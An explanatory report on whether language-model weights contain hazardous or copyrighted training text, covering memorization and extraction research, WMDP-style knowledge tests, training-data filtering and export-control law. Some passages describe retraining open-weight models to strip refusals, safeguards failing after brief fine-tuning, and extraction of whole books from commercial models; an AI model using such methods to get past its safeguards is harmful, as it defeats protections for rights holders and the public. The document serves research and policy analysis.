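# Do Model Weights Contain the Hazardous Information They Were Trained On? The Technical Evidence and the Law

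## What model weights are and what it means for them to contain information

Model weights are the numbers that determine what an AI model outputs for a given input. Developers of large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, set these numbers by training the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Most of that text is harmless, but some may describe pathogens, explosives, nuclear physics or military equipment, and governments restrict some of what people may publish or send abroad on those subjects. A finished model is a set of computer files that anyone who has them can copy. If the training text included restricted information, does a person who shares the files also share that information?

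Whether model weights contain the hazardous information they were trained on is partly a technical question about what the weights hold and partly a legal one, because copyright, export-control and secrecy rules differ on what counts as holding or handing over protected material. The answer also depends a good deal on what "contain" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Tokens, weights and training

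Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay that explains the technology to lawyers, treats the model as a mathematical function. In simplified form, the function is p = f(x; θ), where x is the text so far, p is the list of probabilities and θ (theta) stands for the weights. Everything that training leaves in the model is in θ.

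In their example, the prompt is "once upon a", and a model whose training data included fairy tales will give "time" a very high probability. A separate piece of software, the decoding procedure, then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this step can produce whole pages. Some decoding procedures always take the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time, at least in principle. Most pick at random according to the probabilities. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of "Harry", which might lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another because the pick is random, even though the weights are identical.

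A model's weights are the strengths of the connections between simple computing units arranged in layers. The prompt enters the first layer, each layer's values and connection strengths determine the values in the next, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in a piece of training text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further on smaller, selected datasets, which gives a chatbot its conversational manner and teaches it to refuse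 some requests.

The files contain none of the training text in readable form. A technician can point to the particular 1s and 0s that make up an ordinary computer document, but Lemley and Cooper stress that nobody can generally do this for the content a model has retained. They say companies are not hiding the answer, because the people who build models typically do not know exactly what a model has retained or where. A fact may not even have a single location in the weights. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that the same fact depends on different weights in different tasks. An inspector who searches a weights file for a forbidden sentence will therefore not find it, whether or not the model has retained it.

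The size of a model's weights roughly limits how much information they can contain. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said that its image generator compressed about 100 terabytes of pictures into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That file is 25,000 to 50,000 times smaller than the pictures. A file that small cannot keep most of its training data intact, though it can keep some.

### Open and closed weights

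Developers differ in how much access they give to their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models that anyone can download along with their training data and code. The most important point on that scale for this report is where the weights leave the developer's computers.

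With a closed-weight model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, the developer keeps the weights private, and users send prompts over the internet and get text back. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights and run them on a private machine. Journalists often call such models "open source", but this usually overstates how open they are, since most developers publish the weights and withhold the training data and training code. An outsider can therefore have all the weights and still not know what text the model was trained on.

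A model is also different from the product built around it. ChatGPT is a system that combines one or more models with a chat window and other software, which can include filters on inputs and outputs. A filter may stop a passage from reaching the user without changing the weights. As Lemley and Cooper note, a deployed product may therefore never return a text that its model has memorized. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights without such filters and has to add their own if they want any.

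Open weights let researchers study models for flaws, developers adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, and hospitals or law firms run them without sending confidential data to anyone. But the same access also lets users retrain a model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

Releasing a model's weights is permanent. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it, share it or post it elsewhere. A company can change a closed-weight model for all users at once, but a corrected version of an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to switch to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading internationally and irreversibly, and its priorities include testing before release for worst-case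 misuse, such as deliberate retraining for harm. Once a model is released, courts and regulators can order the developer to stop distributing it, but they cannot recall the copies held by strangers in other countries.

### Three senses of "contain"

Suppose a developer includes a cookbook in a model's training data. One page gives the ingredients and steps for Caesar salad dressing, along with a few paragraphs about the summer the author learned to make it. What might it mean to say that the model's weights now contain the recipe?

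Saying that weights contain information might mean that they hold the wording of a training text. Someone types in the first line of a recipe page, for example, and the model reproduces the rest nearly word for word. Researchers call this memorization, meaning that one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a particular training item. Lemley and Cooper report that one version of Llama generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening.

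It might mean that they hold the *facts*, in no fixed wording. Someone asks how to make Caesar dressing, and the model answers with anchovies, garlic, egg yolks, oil, lemon and Parmesan, in sentences that appear in no book. The training data probably included hundreds of such recipes, and the answer owes something to all of them. Lemley and Cooper's second experiment shows how facts can turn up without the wording. They gave the same Llama model the first few sentences of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in its training data. The model did not reproduce the book. It produced a different story, yet the narrator of that story had the right name, James Stark, and the right nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. (The names need not have come from the novel itself. Reviews and fan pages mention them too.)

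Or it might mean that the weights give the model an *ability to work the facts out*. Suppose the developer had removed every recipe for Caesar dressing before training. The remaining text still explains why egg yolk stops oil and lemon juice from separating, what anchovies do for a sauce and what suits a crisp lettuce. If a user asks for a sharp, salty dressing for romaine, the model may combine these facts into something very close to the missing recipe. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call this latent information, meaning information that was not in the training data but that a user can draw out because of the patterns the model learned. They distinguish it from observed information, which the developer included in the training data. They count whole skills and subjects, such as mathematical reasoning, as latent information too, and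 admit that they have no sharp line between a simple deduction and a skill.

It can be hard for a user to tell a stored fact from one the model worked out on the spot, since both appear as correct answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tries to separate the two. It counts a fact as encoded in the weights if the model can reproduce it in even one setting that resembles the original text, and it reserves "knowledge" for facts the model gets right however the question is phrased. The researchers excluded step-by-step reasoning from the encoding test because a model can also reach a right answer by inference or an educated guess.

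Part of a model's answer may also come from the user's prompt, which makes it harder to tell what the weights contain. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over memorized articles, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes too, because its length, measured from exactly the right point and converted into binary and then into English, will yield the day's lead story. He has a fair point, since content that the prompt has to supply was never in the object. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model is nothing like a toothpick, because training makes it generate some texts far more readily than others. That seems right for the clear cases. A model that continues the cookbook page from its first line contains the page, but repeating a recipe the user has just pasted in is no evidence of what is in the weights. It is harder to decide what the weights contain when a cook has most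 of the recipe and asks the model for the one step she doesn't understand.

### Why the difference matters in law

Copyright protects wording. US law excludes from protection "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", however an author explains it. The U.S. Copyright Office's guide *Works Not Protected by Copyright* applies this rule to recipes. A list of ingredients with simple directions gets no protection, but a creative explanation of how or why to cook the dish may. The Office says, for example, that it would refuse to register a Caesar dressing recipe with eleven ingredients and three brief instructions. The cookbook's author therefore owns her paragraphs about the summer, but anybody may make, describe or sell the dressing. A model that holds only the facts of the recipe, or only the ability to work them out, contains nothing of hers that copyright protects.

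Weapons controls apply to information however it is expressed, so a controlled manufacturing method is still controlled when it is paraphrased, translated or drawn as a diagram. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that export rules cover "specific information" needed to develop, produce or use the items on government control lists. That phrase doesn't require any particular wording, so a model that has memorized no text could still be a concern under these rules.

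Many of the listed items are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and weapons applications. Knowledge can be dual-use too, which creates a serious difficulty when hazardous information can be worked out from it. Bogen and colleagues point out that the contents of a high-school chemistry course are enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, though they add that a formula is a long way from a usable substance. A developer who wanted to remove every route to those formulas would have to remove high-school chemistry. Information that a model can only work out can be set aside for copyright, but it may matter most for weapons. It is also the kind whose boundaries are least clear.

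The consequences differ as well:

- **Copyright:** if weights contain a copy of a protected work, then making the model and downloading it are both acts of copying, which may infringe even if no user ever sees a line of the work, unless a defence such as fair use applies.
- **Export control:** if weights contain controlled information, sending them to another country can require a government licence.
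- **Nuclear secrecy:** if weights contain nuclear-weapons information that US law makes secret from the moment it exists, the file itself becomes something that only authorised people may hold.

### The question in two parts

The technical question is whether a person can get a text's wording, its facts, or an ability to work out those facts from a given set of weights, and how much effort and information the person must supply. Experiments can answer at least part of this question for a particular model and text.

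Experiments alone won't settle which of those findings, if any, makes the weights a copy, a controlled item or a secret under a particular statute. Specialists disagree even about copyright, the area they have debated most. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it under copyright law. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) objects that extracting training data from a model does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, and they note that US courts have not yet faced the issue. There is less guidance on export control. Brockmann writes that the international standards are open to interpretation for AI models and that many states are unsure how to apply them.

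## How training text is stored in weights and measured by extraction

The most direct test researchers have checks whether weights hold the wording of a text. They give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and see whether it produces the rest. When the passage is long and unusual, a success is hard to explain unless the text is in the weights. Results for short passages and common phrases need more careful interpretation. Failures need the most care, because someone checking a model for hazardous documents would like to treat a failure as proof that the document isn't there.

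### What counts as memorization

Cooper and Grimmelmann define memorization in four parts. A model has memorized a piece of training data when:

1. someone can reconstruct from the model
2. an exact or nearly exact copy
3. of a substantial portion
4. of that specific piece of training data.

A copy with a few changed words still counts as memorized, because it only has to be nearly exact. For example, GPT-4 reproduced several paragraphs of a *New York Times* investigation of the city's taxi industry with small alterations ("its signature yellow cabs" became "its yellow cabs"). A stray phrase from the article would not count, because the copy must include a substantial portion of the text. A model can also learn to write competent newspaper prose from thousands of articles without memorizing any specific one.

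Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorization from extraction, regurgitation and reconstruction. Extraction means that a user deliberately gets the model to output a copy of training text. Regurgitation means that the model outputs a copy regardless of what the user wanted, as when a student asks for help with an essay and receives two paragraphs of somebody's article. Reconstruction covers any way of recovering a copy from the model, including methods that do not use ordinary text generation. All three happen after the model is trained, whereas memorization is a condition of the weights that arises during training. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore call regurgitation "a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause".

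When the *Times* sued OpenAI, the company used a common defence, saying that the newspaper had misused ChatGPT to get its articles out. Misuse may well affect who is responsible for the output, but it doesn't affect whether the articles were already in the weights.

Models sometimes reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it, though the text is mostly mundane. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked 200,000 outputs from three models against their training data, which the developers had published in full. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, between 9.0% and 13.6% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens copied from the training data. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, the figure was under 1%. With no prompt, it ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, depending on the model and the body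 of text, and most of the longest copies were software licences, computer code and templated pages. These models had not been trained further to act as chatbots, so the rates may differ for commercial products.

### Could the text come from anywhere else?

If a model outputs a passage that was not in the prompt and is too unlikely to have been produced by chance, the passage must have come from the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann write that "there is nowhere else it could be". The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, quoted in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), makes the same argument for any piece of training data that is large and unique enough.

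Those conditions matter because weights also encode grammar, arithmetic and habits of phrasing, which a model can use to produce text it never memorized. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue that output alone does not prove memorization. Their example is a training item containing a request to calculate 2 to the power of 100 and the 31-digit answer. A model that prints those digits may have memorized them or calculated them.

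In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can complete passages that were deleted from their training data. They trained models from scratch, collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

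The 40% does not disprove the idea that completing a text shows it was in the training data, because many of the passages were still there in slightly different form. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without a copy. So the text did come from the weights, but it may have reached them from a different document than the tester had in mind. For the same reason, deleting one source may not keep a text out of a model, since a reposted version with a changed heading may be enough for the model to learn it. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google, add in a footnote that by "memorization" they do not mean a model "contains" its training data in the sense that anyone can retrieve any item at will. Cooper and Grimmelmann would probably not disagree, since they claim only that the memorized portions are in the model.

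Researchers can separate memorized text from predictable text by testing how often a model completes comparable passages that it cannot have memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on passages from entries that appeared after its training ended. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones. Roughly 24% of the apparent memorization was therefore false positives, because ten tokens is often less than a sentence and many sentences have only one likely ending. With continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%, as Barmina and colleagues report from the same experiments, so predictable text accounts for very little of what the model reproduces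 at that length.

The paper turns this comparison into a formal test. Suppose a researcher has 999 new passages and will accept a false-positive rate of 1%. She scores each passage by how readily the model produces it. A suspected training passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than the tenth-highest-scoring new passage. The 1% limit holds only if the new passages really are new and resemble the suspected ones, which nobody can check perfectly.

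The same test also handles prompts that give the answer away. If a user pastes in a passage and asks for it back, the model will repeat new text as readily as text it was trained on, so the threshold rises and no passage meets it. Other prompts give the answer away less obviously. An earlier method counted a quotation as memorized if a computer search could find a shorter prompt that produced it, and a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky met that standard. But Cooper and colleagues got the same model, Llama 2 13B, to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model may still have memorized the Gretzky line, but the method could not show that it had.

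### Extraction probability

Older tests usually picked the model's most probable token at each step and recorded whether the output matched the training text. The result was a yes or a no, but most real systems produce a memorized passage on some runs but not others. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring the probability that a model produces the passage. The usual version takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and calculates the probability that it outputs exactly the next 50.

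That probability is a product:

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the correct first token of the continuation, p₂ is the probability of the correct second token given the first, and so on. Software gets all of these probabilities by passing the real text through the model once, so nobody has to run the model thousands of times.

A continuation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a 100-token continuation about 0.003%. In their 2025 book study, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks. To reach it over 50 tokens, the model has to give the correct token a probability of about 87.1% on average (a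 geometric average), because 0.871⁵⁰ is about 0.001. Even a model that was completely certain of 47 tokens would only just reach the threshold if it gave the other three 10% each.

Ordinary prose is far less predictable than that. As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on novels from 2025, which came out after the models were trained. For one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage outside the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability above 10⁻¹³ percent, a trillionth of the threshold. Memorized text can far exceed the threshold. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 30B had an extraction probability of 35.2%, so a user would need fewer than three attempts on average to extract it.

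Counting only exact matches misses much of the text that can be extracted. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations that differ from the original by up to five token edits. The chance of extracting one *Gatsby* passage rose from 14.3% for the exact text to at least 71.6% for exact and near-exact versions together. Another passage failed the exact test because the model tended to put a space after a dash. For OLMo 2 32B, the share of tested Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. The higher figure is more relevant because the definition of memorization requires only a near-exact copy.

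A passage can also be memorized without being extractable in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a matched book outside it, and found that probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ were already too high to be explained by predictable writing. At 10⁻²¹, a user would need a billion trillion attempts on average to produce the passage. Cooper and colleagues now use "extractable memorization" only for passages that pass this comparison and are almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. A passage that users can't extract has no practical effect on them, but whether it should matter under a law about copies or secrets is a separate question.

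### What researchers found in 200 books

In the largest study of particular works, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file-sharing and that several developers used for training. They chose half of the 200 at random. The others included famous books, obscure books and works by authors who were suing Meta.

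For each book, the researchers took 100 tokens from the start of the file, calculated the extraction probability of the second half, then moved forward ten characters and repeated this to the end. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. The overlap helps because outsiders don't know where the developer's software split the book for training. The researchers then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell inside at least one extractable continuation.

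Researchers could extract very little of most books from most models. A random passage from Books3 was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B only about 0.6% of the time. But the rate varied widely by book. The same model had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, and extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table gives the share of two books that the researchers could extract at stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is the Richard Kadrey novel that Llama replaced with a different story.

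| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

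The training data of all three models included Books3, which contains both novels. A book's presence in the training data is a poor predictor of whether a model memorizes it.

A model with high coverage of a book will not necessarily write it out. Each test supplies 50 tokens of the book's text, so extracting a whole novel this way would require already having half of it. Llama 3.1 70B, however, generated its near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* from only the first few words of the opening chapter. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics. The researchers call this an extreme case, unrepresentative of most of the books they tested.

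### Commercial models

Closed-weight models are harder to study because outsiders see only their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. In single runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The companies' safeguards did not always prevent extraction.

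*Harry Potter* is again easier to extract than most books. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They extracted nearly the full text of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the eleven and two older ones in the public domain. They used different settings for each model and warn against using the figures to rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect the safeguard as much as what the weights contain.

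Still, the study shows that large-scale memorization occurs beyond Meta's models and open-weight releases. Weights that a company keeps private may also contain whole books.

### Repetition and model size

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorization. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) found that the probability that a model memorizes a passage rises with the logarithm of the number of times the passage appears in the training data, so going from 10 copies to 100 has about the same effect as going from 100 to 1,000. They also found that models memorize simple, repetitive text from fewer copies than complex text.

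Repetition explains some odd results in the book study. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet the researchers could extract four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. These were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines widely quoted online. Repetition would also explain why extraction worked so well on *Harry Potter*.

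Larger models memorize more. In the near-exact tests by Cooper and colleagues, the number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights to 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at 70 billion. Models of similar size can also differ widely. In the book study, about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% to 6% from DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size. Newer Llama models also tend to memorize more than older ones of the same size. Developers' choices, including whether they remove duplicates from the training data, evidently have a large effect, but few companies publish enough about their training for an outsider to tell which choice produced which result.

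### How much text fits in the weights

The extraction studies show what a model has memorized in particular cases, while Morris and colleagues measured how much a model could memorize in total. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The amount of information in random data is also easy to calculate. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048. Picking one item from that list takes 11 bits, so each sequence held 704 bits.

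The researchers then calculated how many fewer bits a program would need to write down the data if it could use the model, and counted that saving as memorized. As they gave a model more sequences, the saving grew and then levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of weights (usually called "parameters" when counted), about 3.6 bits for each one. Doubling the numerical precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83, so most of the extra space in the file did not hold additional data.

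The paper mentions a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. At 3.6 bits each, the parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits per token of training data. Three bits is a reasonable guess for the size of a token of ordinary text when well compressed, and it corresponds to a token that a good predictor gives a one-in-eight chance. On that assumption, the model could store about 9.6 billion tokens, or 0.06% of its training data, if it stored nothing else.

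Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares that figure with an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2, which came from made-up facts instead of random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with a different kind of small model and got about 0.8. These values would reduce the share to roughly 0.04% and 0.01%. The true figure could also be higher than 3.6. Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. They also measured capacity only on models with at most 20 million parameters. Still, no plausible correction would let an 8-billion-parameter model store most of 15 trillion tokens.

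This refutes the claim that a model is a compressed archive of everything its developer trained it on, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular document is absent. On the same assumptions, the model could store 9.6 billion tokens, or 96,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. A technical report of 10,000 tokens would need about 30,000 bits, roughly a millionth of the model's capacity. The report would easily fit, but capacity alone doesn't show whether training would store it.

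### Rare documents and failed attempts

A restricted engineering report is unlikely to be quoted across the web as *Harry Potter* is, and it may appear in the training data only once or a handful of times. Results for widely quoted books are therefore a poor guide to how much of such a report a model has memorized. There is less evidence on rare text, and the findings are mixed.

Some evidence suggests that a model will rarely memorize text it sees only once. Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. As they enlarged the dataset, the models got worse at completing training passages, until they did almost no better than on passages they had never seen. The researchers conclude that, at that point, all successful extraction came from general predictive skill. But this result is an average, and a handful of memorized documents among millions would barely change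 it.

Duan and colleagues picked complex passages that appeared only once, early in training, and tested the model on them at intervals during the rest of training. Most were never memorized. Some stayed memorized throughout the part of training that the researchers examined. Many that the model failed to reproduce in one test came back in a later one, although it had not been trained on them again in between. Small random changes to the weights could also make the model reproduce such passages again. The researchers call this latent memorization, and it means that a test on the finished model can miss text that is still stored in the weights.

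Their printed examples are less alarming than the conclusion. One is an automated reply from a software help channel and another is a blog disclaimer, and near copies of such text usually exist elsewhere on the web. The researchers repeated the analysis without any passage that shared 30 or more tokens with another, but Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that looser resemblances can also help a model reproduce a passage.

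The most direct recent evidence comes from Barmina and colleagues, who could search the full training data for every copied stretch. Most long copies came from text with many duplicates. Yet 6.6% of the unprompted outputs of a model called Comma contained a stretch of at least 50 tokens that occurred exactly once in the training data. That is more than one would expect from the averages of Morris and colleagues. Some of these stretches may come from templates in which only a name or date changes, so nearly identical text may appear many times in the data. Even so, it is not safe to assume that a model won't memorize text that appears only once. A model has most likely not memorized a given rare technical document word for word, but nobody has measured the chance that it has. None of these studies used weapons documents or controlled technical data.

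Failing to extract a document does not prove that it is absent from the weights. The prompt may have been too short. With 50 tokens of context, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and with 800 tokens nearly 80%. The model may also have produced a near-exact version that an exact test rejected, or a safeguard may have blocked the output. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* notes that further training can also make a model produce text that earlier attempts missed. Cooper and colleagues therefore use their formal test only to support claims of memorization, and draw no conclusion about passages that fall below its threshold.

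To calculate an extraction probability, a tester needs the passage itself and access to the model's probabilities. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model for passages from a bestseller. Testing a closed-weight model for a secret report is harder because the tester needs clearance to read the report and the developer's cooperation. Even then, the test would measure only how likely the model is to reproduce the report's wording.

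## Hazardous knowledge that is not stored as text

A model can explain the contents of a technical report even if no extraction test recovers the report's text. Weapons controls cover the facts in any wording, so researchers looking for hazardous knowledge have to test for more than copied text. Some ask the model questions, some compare a model trained with hazardous text to one trained without it, and some try to remove the knowledge from a finished model and see whether it comes back.

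### Multiple-choice tests

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known public test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It consists of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The original paper reports 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Later researchers use a somewhat smaller set, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists as about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

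The test is only a proxy because a public test made of real weapons information would give that information to anyone who downloaded it. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or is one component of it. The team removed questions that specialists flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped assess the final set against US export-control rules. The public test should therefore contain no controlled information, so a high score can't show directly that a model has any.

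The team had some evidence that the proxy works. It had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after the researchers tried to remove the models' biology knowledge. But this test covered only two models, and the private questions came from the same team in the same format. Li and colleagues also give low scores more weight than high ones. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help a would-be attacker, but a model may score high and still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

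Multiple-choice scores also overstate what a model knows, because some of the right answers are guesses. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of g. Then:

score = k + (1 − k) × g

Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions. If it guessed blindly among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, 25% of its guesses would be right, and it would know about 54% of the answers. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that guessed that well would need to know only about 36% of the answers to score 65.5%. The calculation is crude because a model can partly know an answer, but it shows how much of a respectable score might come from test-taking tricks.

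To keep models from working out answers from the options alone, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer that way, which left 868. They also ran a version of the test in which the model is never shown the options together, and software compares the probability the model assigns to each answer.

### Requests for controlled information

The Law Reform Institute, which wants US agencies to reassess how export controls apply to AI output, tried a more direct test. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that the institute asked models for information of the kind covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's export rules for defence articles. The institute and an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items fall under the rules tested models from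 four leading US developers on several categories of military equipment. They asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

The institute describes this as a proof of concept. It did not measure how often the models produced such information, and nobody built anything to check that the answers were right. It also keeps the categories secret to avoid helping people get around the rules, so outsiders can't repeat the test. "Likely" is one expert's judgment, and no agency has ruled on the answers.

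The accuracy problem seems the most serious of these. An expert can often recognize the kind of document the rules cover without knowing whether the design in it would work. A model that writes plausible but faulty specifications might therefore do well on this test, even though its weights hold less hazardous information than the result suggests.

The test also can't show whether a model learned the information from one document or combined it from many harmless ones. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that commercial models have learned only general science. Whether their answers legally count as exports depends on the definitions in the rules.

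Export controls also make this kind of testing harder. As Lawfare explained in December 2025, the ITAR require government authorisation for virtually any export of controlled technical data to foreign persons. A team that tests a model for hazardous biology may therefore have to worry about informal conversations with foreign colleagues.

### Training without the hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted to know what a model would be like if it had never been trained on the hazardous text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used the full data for one model and, for the others, versions from which they had removed text related to dual-use biology.

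The filter worked in two stages. Software first searched each document for terms from a list based on about 24,000 biology papers, and kept the over 90% of documents that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model then classified the rest by whether they were about the hazardous topics. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8.4% of the main training data. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

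The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. On the hazardous biology questions without visible options, only the unfiltered model did better than chance, so its knowledge must have come from the removed documents.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models still lagged behind the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. They think the harder part for an attacker would be assembling good training material, since the WMDP questions and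 documents alone cost over $200,000 and took much expert time.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information that somebody gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, even though they lacked the facts themselves. As with the pasted-in recipe, this does not show what is in the weights, but it means that a filtered model connected to a search engine may be nearly as informative as an unfiltered one. The researchers point out that in such cases the user could also have found and read the paper without the model.

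These models were weak by the standards of 2025, let alone late 2026. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered one once it passed 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology test, barely above what the longest-answer trick achieves. None of the models had chatbot training. The researchers note that tests like theirs can set only a lower limit on what an attacker could extract, because a better method might exist.

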